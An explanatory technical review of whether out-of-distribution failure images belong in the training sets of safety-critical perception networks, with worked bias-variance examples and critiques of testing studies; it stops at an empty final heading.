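# Adding out-of-distribution failure cases to training sets in safety-critical perception

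## The question and the terms it needs

A perception network is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as where the pedestrians are, where the lane runs and which sign is ahead. In cars, trains and aircraft, a mistake here can kill someone, so engineers search for images on which the network fails rather than waiting for it to fail in service. They often generate these images with a simulator, with a generative model, or by altering a real photograph. They then retrain the network on the images they found. Some of these images are very different from anything the system will meet, and engineers disagree about whether they belong in the training set.

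Suppose a search produces a picture of a street in heavy snow, and the pedestrian detector, a network that draws boxes around people, draws no box around a figure in a pale coat at the kerb. An engineer has to decide whether to add the picture to the training set and train again. The decision would change if the manufacturer sold the car only for use in a warm, dry region, if the picture came from an image generator and the figure was, on a second look, a smear with one leg, or if the label file was wrong. Yet the number that brought the picture to the engineer's attention could be the same in every case.

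### Loss, retraining and the loop

That number is the loss. It measures how far the network's output is from the given label, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the network assigns probability *p* to the given label, the loss on that sample is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A detector's loss has further terms for the position of the box, which work on the same principle. A high-loss sample is an input and label for which the loss is large, whatever the cause.

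During training, software computes the average loss over many samples, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower that average, and repeats. Retraining means starting this process again, or continuing it, with an enlarged or reweighted training set. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) point out that standard loss functions count every sample equally. Safety engineers, by contrast, weight how often a situation arises by how bad the outcome would be. Adding extra samples of a rare case is one way to account for severity indirectly, because it makes the case look more frequent than it is.

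The effect can be disproportionately large for the number of images added. Suppose a training set has 100,000 ordinary images with a loss of 0.1 each, and an engineer adds 1,000 failures with a loss of 4.6 each. The failures make up one per cent of the set but about 30 per cent of the total loss when retraining starts.

Many teams automate the search as a loop in which they generate examples, find failures and retrain the model. In *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025), a generator adds cracks and other defects to pictures of roads. Its training objective includes the detector's loss with the sign reversed, which pushes it towards defects that the detector misses. Because the generator chooses where each defect goes, the location needs no separate labelling. The method then retrains the detector on the real and generated images together. *SafeFix*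 (2025) runs a similar loop but uses a vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, to screen the generated images before adding them to the original data.

Repeating the cycle of adding failure cases and retraining may bring little further improvement. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a study of networks that detect AI-generated images, found that the first round raised average balanced accuracy by 14.6%, while two further rounds added 1.3% and 0.7%. These figures may not carry over to driving, which is a different task.

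### Four meanings of "outside"

When an engineer calls the snowy picture an outlier, the word can mean four different things.

Every training set has a statistical pattern, called its training distribution, and researchers call an input that departs from this pattern out-of-distribution, or OOD. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car for winter use but recorded its training images between April and October. Heavy snow is then OOD, even though the car is meant to work in it. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) treats this combination as a defect in the training data. Such defects arise easily. One engineer in the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that images containing animals are hard to collect and that someone has to mine the recordings for them.

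"Out-of-distribution" can also mean that the picture lies outside the intended domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to separate this from the previous meaning. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, but the network may still fail to learn it. They also describe signs that the network misses because of how engineers set up the training, which more images of the same kind might not fix. An image can also be familiar to the network but outside the domain. For example, a shuttle restricted to daylight may use a detector trained on a public dataset with many night scenes.

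Third, the picture may not be a valid sample. A sample is valid if a competent human can confidently give it a label from the task's own set. Image generators produce many invalid samples. *PEDRA* (2025), an evaluation of generated street video, lists pedestrians who vanish in mid-stride, people who merge into one another, and distorted objects that are neither pedestrian nor vehicle. No label in the detector's set fits such an object. But an invalid sample can also show something real. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) cites a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes whose classes do not include dogs. Any human can name a dog crossing the road, but the network has no correct label for it.

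Finally, a usable image may have the wrong label. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) describes how digits deform, and sometimes one disappears, when a generator has to fit a three-digit speed limit onto a very flattened sign. If the request was for 120 and the image shows 20, the result is a usable image of a 20 sign labeled 120. Engineers use the term "label preservation" for whether an altered or generated image still fits the label of the image or request it came from.

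Suppose a network gives the filed label a probability of 0.01 in one example each of the snowy street, the Chinese sign, the distorted object and the 20 sign. The loss is 4.6 in all four cases, because it depends only on the network's output and the label. Retraining on the snowy street corrects a fault, but retraining on the 20 sign penalizes the network for reading the sign correctly.

Loss also doesn't reflect how dangerous a mistake is. Abrecht and colleagues note that cross-entropy doesn't account for this, even though classifying a person as road is far worse than classifying a bus as a truck. Knowing that an input is unfamiliar isn't enough either, because, as Ferreira and colleagues stress, some OOD inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe. The judgement of which cases are dangerous has to come from people or from a validator, an automatic test that accepts or discards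 generated samples during development.

### The operational design domain and the ISO scenario areas

Engineers call a vehicle's intended domain its operational design domain, or ODD. *J3016* (2021), SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation, gives the usual definition. An ODD is the set of operating conditions that makers specifically designed a system to handle, including limits on weather, place and time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One example in *J3016* is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The manufacturer sets these limits, which generally reflect what the technology can do, though SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can play a part.

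An ODD is a description in words, so it can be hard to tell whether a particular image falls inside it. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the domain as humans describe it, in terms of weather, roads and traffic participants, from the distribution of pixels that reaches the network. Nobody can specify the domain down to the level of pixels. "Light snow" covers an enormous number of pictures, and the point at which it turns into heavy snow is a matter of judgement. A statistical test can estimate how far an image lies from the training data, but it cannot determine whether the image falls inside the ODD.

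The other two terms come from *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which engineers know as ISO 21448 or SOTIF. The standard covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, which makes it relevant to machine learning. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is called a triggering condition, and the system's poor accuracy is called a functional insufficiency.

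ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe ("hazardous" in the standard). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that verification concentrates on known unsafe scenarios and validation on unknown unsafe ones. The aim is to shrink the unknown unsafe area, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no method for measuring how large the set of unsafe scenarios is.

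A search that finds a real failure therefore moves a scenario from unknown unsafe to known unsafe. The car is no safer at that point, but its makers now know which scenario they have to address. A single image in which a detector misses a distant figure does not necessarily expose an unsafe scenario, because a scenario in the standard unfolds over time and "hazardous" refers to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. A distorted object that exists only in a generator's output is not a driving scenario, so it does not belong in any of the four areas.

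### The options

Six things can happen to the image, and a team may choose more than one.

- The engineer adds it to the training set with its ordinary label, here "pedestrian", and retrains.
- The engineer adds it under the label "unknown", so that the network learns to withhold a confident answer on inputs of that kind.
- The engineer keeps it out of training and uses it only for testing. Sahu and Carlan build test sets this way and count a drop in measured performance as a sign that the new images are useful. They would still filter suggested combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, by how likely they are in real life.
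- The engineer discards it.
- The team leaves the network alone and has the vehicle reject such inputs in operation, by means of a runtime monitor, a component that watches the network's inputs or outputs.
- The manufacturer redraws the domain, for example by withdrawing the car from service in heavy snow.

ISO 21448 allows several of these. Its list of measures includes modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing authority back to the driver. Hodge and colleagues likewise expect the discovery of edge cases to lead to changes in the design, the algorithm or the ODD. For testing, *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that data for measuring operational performance represent conditions in the proportions expected on the road. A collection of failures doesn't match those proportions, so a team that keeps one also needs a separate, representative test set.

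The case for adding images from outside the ODD is that cars can still encounter those conditions. Fog can form in minutes. A car with Level 4 automation, which must manage without a human to take over, has to bring itself to a safe stop when it leaves its ODD, and it needs working perception to do so. Drivers also switch systems on where they should not, and ISO's standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Streets change too. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets and whose riders a detector would generally classify as pedestrians. Without suitable training, a network still produces an output for such inputs, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that it can be wrong with high confidence. Supporters therefore see little reason to withhold a valid, correctly labelled image from training.

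The case against adding the image is that a network has a fixed number of parameters, and fitting them to conditions the car will never meet may worsen its fit to the streets where it drives every day. Abrecht and colleagues caution that supplementing the data for under-represented cases may affect performance on others, and that training on deliberately misleading images can reduce performance on ordinary ones. Generated pictures may also differ from those of the car's own camera in ways that introduce new biases. Loss on the added images will usually fall after retraining, and this can easily be mistaken for evidence that the car is safer. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that even ordinary held-out test images can support such a conclusion. They cite a conservative lower bound of 10^400 for the number of distinct 1200-by-1200-pixel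 pictures a camera could take, and they argue that a representative sample is infeasible in many domains. A set of generated failures is even less like a random sample, because the search picked images on which the network failed.

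## A one-dimensional classifier: why outside data can help and then harm

The number of training images from outside the intended domain partly determines whether they worsen a network's performance inside it. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a classifier simple enough for a reader to work out its error by hand.

The classifier assigns each sample to one of two classes based on a single number, such as a score for how much an image patch looks like a pedestrian. In the target distribution, which here represents the intended domain, the scores of one class scatter around −μ and those of the other around +μ, both with standard deviation σ. The best threshold is therefore zero, but the classifier has to estimate it from data. It uses the midpoint between the two classes' average scores in the training set.

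The training set holds *n* target samples, half from each class. An engineer then adds *m* OOD samples, again half from each class. Their scores are all higher by Δ, as might happen if snow brightened every patch. Training treats all *n* + *m* samples alike.

### The threshold's error

Random variation in the scores moves the threshold away from zero. An average of *k* independent scores has variance σ²/*k*. Each class average uses (*n* + *m*)/2 scores, so its variance is 2σ²/(*n* + *m*). The threshold is half the sum of the two averages, so its variance is σ²/(*n* + *m*). Every added sample, including a shifted one, lowers this variance.

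The shift also moves the threshold. A fraction *m*/(*n* + *m*) of the scores in each class is too high by Δ, so both averages, and the midpoint between them, are too high by *m*Δ/(*n* + *m*) on average. This is the bias. The threshold's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias:

MSE = σ²/(*n* + *m*) + (*m*Δ/(*n* + *m*))²

Here is the result for 100 target samples and σ = 1, with a small shift and a large one.

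| Added samples *m* | Variance | Squared bias, Δ = 0.15 | Error, Δ = 0.15 | Error, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 28 | 0.0078 | 0.0011 | 0.0089 | 0.0557 |
| 80 | 0.0056 | 0.0044 | 0.0100 | 0.2031 |
| 300 | 0.0025 | 0.0127 | 0.0152 | 0.5650 |

With the small shift, 28 added samples cut the error by about 11%. At 80 the error is back to its starting value, and at 300 it is about 50% higher. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest error at *m* = *n*σ²/(2*n*Δ² − σ²), about 28.6 here. The error returns to its starting value at *m* = *n*σ²/(*n*Δ² − σ²), exactly 80 here. With Δ = 1, the second formula gives 1.01, so about one added sample cancels the gain. If Δ is below about 0.07, the error keeps falling however many samples the engineer adds.

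The caption of the paper's main figure gives 28 as the best number of added samples for a shift of 1.6. This is confusing because the derivation in the appendix uses a variance of 1, which would make the optimum a fifth of one sample. According to a later part of the appendix, the plots use σ = 10 and μ = 5, so the shift is only 0.16 standard deviations. The optimum is then about 24, and the curve is so flat there that 28 does almost as well.

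With the plotted values, adding OOD samples barely changes the classification error. The classes overlap so much that even a perfect threshold misclassifies 30.85% of target samples. According to the paper's formula, training on 100 target samples alone gives an error rate of 30.94%. Adding the best number of OOD samples lowers this to 30.93%, and adding an unlimited number raises it to 31.08%. The example proves that a dip in error can exist, but this one is too small to be useful.

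De Silva and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no other work had predicted or demonstrated this pattern. However, *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar curve for linear regression on pooled data when the two sources follow different rules, and concludes that one should add the outside data progressively.

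### The same pattern in images

No single threshold suits both kinds of sample in this example, because the best threshold for the shifted samples is Δ. A neural network is more flexible and could in principle learn one rule for clear weather and another for snow, so the harm might disappear.

De Silva and colleagues found that outside data could also help and then harm neural networks. In one experiment, networks learned to tell birds from cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, using 100 ordinary images and a growing number of rotated ones. Adding slightly rotated images steadily lowered the error on ordinary images. At larger angles, the error fell and then rose again. In a small convolutional network, adding 50 images rotated by 135° for every ordinary one left the error higher than with no rotated images. Blur had a similar effect in a test with frogs and horses.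 Adding lightly blurred images helped throughout, but with heavily blurred images the error fell and then rose.

The team also used PACS and DomainNet, benchmarks that show the same kinds of object in several styles. When the task was to recognise dogs, elephants and horses in photographs, adding sketches made the error fall and then rise. In a 40-class animal task from DomainNet, two of the three added styles had the same effect, although that network was wrong on 85% of test images, against 97.5% for random guessing. CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken pictures from the larger ImageNet collection, was an exception. Adding ImageNet pictures kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10, though more slowly than adding more CIFAR-10 pictures would have.

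These training sets are very small. The PACS test used 30 target photographs and the two-class DomainNet test used 50. When De Silva and colleagues increased the target data, the dip became shallower or vanished, and the formula explains why. With 10,000 target samples and a shift of 0.15, the best number of added samples is still about 22, but adding them cuts the threshold's error by only 0.1%, compared with 11% before. The bias depends only on the fraction of OOD samples, so adding the same fraction to a larger set introduces the same bias, with much less variance left to remove. A manufacturer with millions of street images should therefore not expect a general benefit from a few unusual ones. De Silva and colleagues point out that the dip can persist in large sets if the task needs even more data. This may apply to rare classes, since a set of a million pictures might still include only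 a hundred wheelchair users.

All of these tests measured error on ordinary images. A team might accept some increase in that error if the added data prepared the network for unfamiliar conditions, but that isn't guaranteed. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) describes networks trained on upright images and images rotated by 60°, then tested at other angles. More training data helped at small unseen angles, but at large ones the error again fell and then rose as data was added.

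The usual remedies did not remove the harm either. De Silva and colleagues tested three of them with birds and cats as the target and ships and trucks as the OOD samples. This is a severe test, because the network has only two outputs and a ship has to share one of them with an animal. The first remedy was random cropping and flipping, and the second was pre-training on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats before fine-tuning on the mixture. The third was tuning the training settings on a validation set of target images only, which a team could do only if it knew which images were OOD. Cropping, flipping and pre-training lowered the overall error, but under all three remedies the error still rose as the share of ships and trucks grew.

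### Giving the added samples less weight

Weighting the two kinds of sample differently did work. Training then minimises α times the average loss on target samples plus (1 − α) times the average loss on OOD samples. With α = 1, the OOD samples have no influence.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) had analysed this objective earlier. It derives an upper bound on the target error and finds the α that minimises the bound. This α depends on the number of samples of each kind, the complexity *d* of the family of classifiers, and a measure *A* of how far apart the two sources are. Once there are more than *d*/*A*² target samples, the best α by this bound is 1, and no amount of outside data is worth using. In the paper's illustration, with *d* = 1,601 and *A* = 0.715, this threshold is about 3,130 target samples. In experiments on telling favourable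 from unfavourable product reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as the outside source, the α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low error.

However, the bound is loose. When De Silva and colleagues computed it for their threshold classifier, it was far above the true error and, in the main example, did not show the dip. The bound's rule of ignoring outside data altogether is also stricter than the exact calculation requires. If the classifier estimates one threshold from the target samples and another from the OOD samples, then combines them with weight *w* on the OOD one, the error is (1 − *w*)²σ²/*n* + *w*²(σ²/*m* + Δ²). In the last row of the table, with 300 added samples, simple pooling gives the OOD threshold a weight of 0.75, and the error for Δ = 0.15 is 0.0152. The best weight is 0.28, which lowers the error to 0.0072, less than simple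 pooling achieved with any number of added samples. For Δ = 1, the best weight is about 0.01 and the error is 0.0099, so the added samples have almost no effect. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) shows more generally that, when estimating an average, outside data always helps if given the best weight, whatever its distance from the target.

The image experiments showed the same pattern, with the best α close to 1 when the OOD samples were very different, but never exactly 1. De Silva and colleagues present the method only as a proof of concept because the team must know which samples are OOD and have a held-out set of target samples for choosing α. The first requirement is hard to meet for images gathered from the web or from a fleet. It is easier to meet for generated failures, because a team normally has a record of which images it generated and can give that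 whole batch a lower weight.

A team could also decide batch by batch whether to add outside data. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) adds outside samples in chunks, estimates from the data whether each chunk would lower the target error, and accepts it only if so. Its guarantee covers linear models, and a perception network is far from linear. A team could instead use only part of each outside image. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) describes a way to train image generators using crops of outside pictures. In one experiment, pictures of cats improved a generator of dog pictures.

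### Harm from correctly labelled data

Supporters of adding failure images can object that the threshold example is unfair to their case. The shifted scores in that example need a different threshold, but a pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian, so one correct rule covers both snow and sunshine. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws*, analyse regression in which both sources follow the same rule but differ in which inputs are common, and can also differ in how noisy the labels are. They prove that for suitable proportions, the target error can fall at a faster rate on the mixture than on either source alone. The outside source can supply information about features that rarely vary in the target data.

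A shared rule does not make every addition safe, though. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model that has one coefficient for each of its three inputs. The training set is a single point, (0, 0, 1), whose label determines the third coefficient but not the first two. The training method picks the perfectly fitting setting with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, so it sets the first two to zero.

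Suppose their true values are 1 and 0. The engineer now adds the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. This point determines the sum of the first two coefficients but not their individual values, and setting each to ½ gives the smallest sum of squares. The error in the first coefficient falls from 1 to ½, while the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first in ordinary data, the expected squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4, or 2.75. With these coefficients, adding the point increases the expected error whenever the second input's variance is more than three times the first's.

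The label is correct, there is no noise, and the model can represent the truth exactly. The harm arises because the data don't fully determine the coefficients, and the training method settles on values that work poorly for ordinary inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this harm cannot occur if the enlarged training set determines every coefficient, or if ordinary inputs vary equally in all directions. Adding a single point is also safe if it lies along one of the main axes of variation in the ordinary data. The scaling laws of Wu and colleagues assume that both data sources vary along the same axes, an assumption that the point (1, 1, 0) violates.

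Adversarial training shows the effect in real networks. An algorithm computes barely visible changes to the training images that make the current network fail, and training continues on the altered images with their original labels. When Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0.8% to 45.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. This drop was smaller with larger training sets, as one would expect if a shortage of data caused it.

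Their remedy is robust self-training, which other researchers had introduced to improve accuracy under attack. The team first trains a network normally and uses it to label many unlabelled images. It then trains a second network on both the originally labelled and the newly labelled images, with adversarial changes to both. Training on the first network's labels keeps the second network's answers on ordinary images close to the first's. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the method never raises the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, it reached 91.8% on ordinary images and 58.5% under attack, recovering somewhat more than half of the lost accuracy while also improving robustness. Car makers record far more footage than they can label, so they already have the unlabelled images this method needs.

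Some additions do not reduce ordinary accuracy at first. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on images rotated by up to 30° and shifted slightly, choosing the worst of ten random variants each time, ordinary accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar result for a simplified mathematical model of a network. Over a wide range of strengths, altered copies of the training data reduced variance and left bias largely unchanged. Bias rose markedly only when the alterations were unrealistically strong.

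### Failure cases are not random draws

The OOD samples in the threshold example are random draws from a shifted distribution. An engineer chooses failure cases because the network got them wrong, and this selection can cause bias even without a distribution shift. Adversarial images are also chosen this way, but each is an ordinary picture with a barely visible change, whereas a failure case may be a visibly unusual scene, such as a street in heavy snow.

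Suppose the threshold classifier's class averages are −1 for background and +1 for pedestrians, with σ = 1 and 50 samples of each. A threshold at zero misses 15.9% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 15.9% of background patches. The engineer adds 28 correctly labelled pedestrians from the same distribution, chosen because they scored below zero. Their average score is about −0.53. This lowers the pedestrian average from 1 to 0.45 and moves the threshold to −0.27. The squared bias is about 0.075, more than seven times the classifier's previous error of 0.0100. Adding 28 pedestrians picked at random would have caused no bias.

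Misses fall to 10.1% in this example, while false alarms rise to 23.4%. The average of the two rates rises slightly, so the classifier is worse by the measure De Silva and colleagues use. A safety engineer might still prefer it, because hitting a pedestrian is worse than braking for a shadow. But the engineer could have made the same trade-off by moving the threshold directly, and would then have known its size.

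*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) tests one-sided additions in medical imaging by adding abnormal cases, and no normal ones, from other collections to a training set of breast scans. The probability that the network ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one fell from 0.737 with the original data to 0.644 with one outside collection added, 0.640 with the other, and 0.620 with both. When every added image is abnormal, any visual trace of the collection it came from also predicts the label, and a network can learn that trace instead of the disease. Generated street scenes carry the same risk if every one of them contains a pedestrian.

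## Image classifiers retrained on errors sorted by distribution

Software-testing researchers have studied retraining on failure cases instead of random draws. They generate thousands of images that a classifier gets wrong, sort them by how close they are to the training data, and retrain the classifier on either the close or the distant errors. Some conclude that only the close errors are worth adding, others that the distant ones are needed too.

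Most of the experiments use small, standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

### How coverage-guided testing finds errors

Many of the generated errors come from coverage-guided testing, a method borrowed from ordinary software, where programmers record which lines of code their tests have run and then write tests that reach the rest. A network's behaviour doesn't depend on which lines run, so researchers track its neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the test images activate. A finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides each neuron's range of activity into *k* sections and counts how many sections the images reach.

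The testing tool starts from labeled training images, called seeds. It alters a seed, for instance by rotating or brightening it, and runs the network on the result. If the network still gives the seed's label and coverage has increased, the tool adds the altered image to the seeds and can alter it again. If the network gives a different label, the tool records an error. This method assumes that the seed's label is still correct for the altered image.

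The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites findings that higher coverage does not correlate with better networks and that test generators often fail to preserve the correct label.

### Retraining on one kind of error at a time

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection in *Cats are not fish*. A recorded error might reveal a defect in the network or come from an image so unlike the training data that nobody should expect a correct answer. The team studied 42 networks in 451 experimental configurations, with 1.2 million test images. It compared five methods of detecting out-of-distribution images and used the best one to sort the generated errors. Retraining that took the distribution into account outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

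*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), a short follow-up paper, describes a simpler experiment with one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Berend scored each image with Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a network to tell its usual images from a collection of others. The cut-off was the 99th percentile of the training images' scores, so one training image in a hundred would count as OOD. Berend then ran the testing tool with and without this check.

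| Dataset and coverage measure | Errors without the check | Errors with the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55.44% |
| CIFAR-10, k-multisection | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.76% |
| MNIST, neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 12.77% |
| MNIST, k-multisection | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.72% |

Berend interprets the reduction as the share of errors that are probably irrelevant to the network's task. There are two reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. First, with neuron coverage, the check also cut the number of correctly classified images by 62% on CIFAR-10 and 79% on MNIST, so many of the images it removed were ones the network had classified correctly. Second, the number of correctly classified images rose in one case, from 16,370 to 16,413, which couldn't happen if the check only deleted images from a fixed list. The counts with and without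 the check probably come from separate searches, in which case the reduction is only an estimate of the OOD share.

Berend added 10,000 errors to the original training set, chosen at random, from in-distribution errors only, or from OOD errors only, and tested the retrained networks on 2,000 other errors. The network retrained on in-distribution errors was 10.05% more accurate than the one retrained on random errors. With OOD errors only, accuracy "decreases on average by 54.62%".

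The paper gives no baseline for this decrease. The baseline is probably one of the other retrained networks, since the original network should score zero on a test set made up of its own errors, leaving no room for a decrease. If so, the figure means that retraining on OOD errors helped the network far less on the test errors than the other retraining did, not that it ruined a working classifier.

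The result also depends heavily on the mix of errors in the test set. Berend describes them as those "which all frameworks identified", meaning the study's testing tools, but does not give the share that was OOD. Suppose retraining corrects 80% of new errors of the kind the network trained on and 30% of the other kind. If 90% of the test errors are in-distribution, training on in-distribution errors corrects 75% of the test errors and training on OOD errors corrects 35%. If 90% are OOD, the two figures swap.

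Adding the same number of errors to each training set also confounds the comparison. By the counts for neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, 10,000 errors picked at random would include only about 4,500 in-distribution ones. The in-distribution network therefore saw more than twice as many in-distribution errors, which could explain its 10.05% advantage even if the OOD errors did no harm. A test for harm would keep the in-distribution errors fixed and add OOD errors to them, as De Silva and colleagues did with their target images. The results also include no accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't show how retraining affected performance inside the intended domain.

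### Searching for variety instead

Xiaofei Xie, a co-author of *Cats are not fish*, later worked on a tool based on nearly the opposite view. *DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) argues that a digit in unusual handwriting is unlike the training data but still a digit, and that a deployed network may well encounter it. The paper shows generated images that an earlier validator rejected but a person can read.

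Most testing tools alter one image at a time. DistXplore alters a whole set, which the team calls a test suite, and measures how far the suite as a whole lies from the training images of another class. The measure is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two sets of images *X* and *Y* it is

MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′)

The similarity score *k* is 1 when the network produces identical raw class scores for two images and approaches 0 as those scores move apart. If the network responds to both sets in the same way, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the scores within each set are tightly clustered and the two clusters are far apart, the MMD approaches 1 − 0 + 1, or 2.

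Suppose the suite contains 100 images of the digit 3 and the target class is 8. A genetic algorithm makes 100 altered versions of the suite. In each round, it keeps the best version, exchanges images between other good versions and alters some images further, for up to 30 rounds. As the MMD falls, the 3s become harder for the network to distinguish from 8s. Limits on the size of the alterations are meant to keep the images legible. When Wang and colleagues checked 10,000 errors per network by hand, more than 95% were valid on every dataset.

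For retraining, the team wants variety more than difficulty. It divides the range of MMD values for each target class into intervals and defines diversity as the fraction of intervals that the suites occupy. With ten classes and ten intervals, the suites for one class have 9 × 10 = 90 intervals to fill, so filling 45 gives a diversity of 0.5. The experiments used one suite for each interval and each pair of classes, or 900 in all.

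Wang and colleagues compared DistXplore with 14 other methods, using ten networks across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each method supplied the same number of images for retraining. The test set again consisted entirely of errors, 9,000 from each of four kinds of tool, generated from new seeds. The paper reports an average gain of 5.2% over the other methods, which the detailed results show is the average lead, in percentage points, over the best rival for each network. Networks retrained on DistXplore's images classified 79% of the test errors correctly on average. Variety accounts for much of this, since the average fell to 65% when the images generated for each class were aimed at only one target class, with their number unchanged.

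One of the competing methods, from *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), generates only images close to the training distribution. Its networks averaged 62% in this comparison. The breakdown for one CIFAR-10 network complicates the comparison's apparently strong evidence for training on OOD images. The figures are the share of test errors that the retrained network classified correctly.

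| Errors used for retraining | Tested on DistXplore's errors | On adversarial attacks | On DeepHunter's errors | On errors from distribution-aware tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 59% | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| An adversarial attack (BIM) | 7% | 95% | 9% | 53% |
| DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool | 36% | 66% | 37% | 73% |
| Hierarchical testing | 4% | 60% | 6% | 51% |

Adversarial attacks and hierarchical testing add faint noise to an image, whereas DistXplore and DeepHunter also rotate and shift it. Retraining a network on noisy images does little to help it classify rotated ones, so the gap between DistXplore and hierarchical testing reflects the type of alteration as well as the distance from the training data. DeepHunter is a fairer comparison because it uses the same alterations as DistXplore. Networks retrained with either method perform equally well on DeepHunter's errors,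 but those retrained with DistXplore perform better on the rest. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes earlier work in which retraining on one generator's errors also failed to repair those found by another.

The overall scores for this network also look wrong. For all nine methods in the breakdown, the overall score given is just the score on the last column. DistXplore's is given as 83%, but its four scores average 64%. DistXplore would still lead on the four-column average, by a wider margin, but the 5.2% shouldn't be treated as exact.

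### Two meanings of OOD

This disagreement is partly about terminology. Berend defines an OOD error as one that follows a different distribution and "is not relevant to the DL task", and gives the example of a network trained on cars and then shown aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues would call the aeroplane invalid, but they hold that an OOD image can also be valid. Neither side proposes training a car classifier on aeroplanes labelled as cars.

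In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) distinguish semantic shift, which introduces new classes, such as aeroplanes, from covariate shift, which changes how images look but leaves their labels correct. In *OoDAnalyzer*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) use OOD in a sense closer to covariate shift, for samples that the training data cover poorly. For example, a classifier trained only on dark dogs and light cats confidently misclassifies a white dog. They propose labelling more such images and adding them to the training set. The argument for leaving OOD images out of training doesn't apply here, because a white dog belongs to a class the classifier already has.

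Berend defined OOD errors in terms of relevance to the task but tested altered copies of training images, mostly rotated or recoloured versions of things the network was supposed to recognise. An OOD score can't reliably distinguish such images from ones that are irrelevant to the task. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, used the same scoring method on Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as the images from a different task. They measured how much the spread of scores in each set differed from that of the training images, and got 0.44 for the digits and 0.62 for brightened pictures of clothes. The brightened clothes were therefore rated further from the training data than the digits, even though a clothing classifier has correct labels for the clothes and none for the digits.

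A filter based on distribution can also make the opposite mistake. Huang and colleagues point out that an image can fit the training distribution perfectly and have the wrong label. In one of their examples, a method that draws images from a learned distribution started from a 7 and produced what looks like a 1. If the image is still labelled 7, it is mislabelled like the 20 sign filed as 120, but the filter would keep it because it looks like an ordinary digit.

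Neither Berend nor Wang and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary images after retraining, so their papers don't show whether training on valid OOD images lowers it.

### What retraining does to ordinary accuracy

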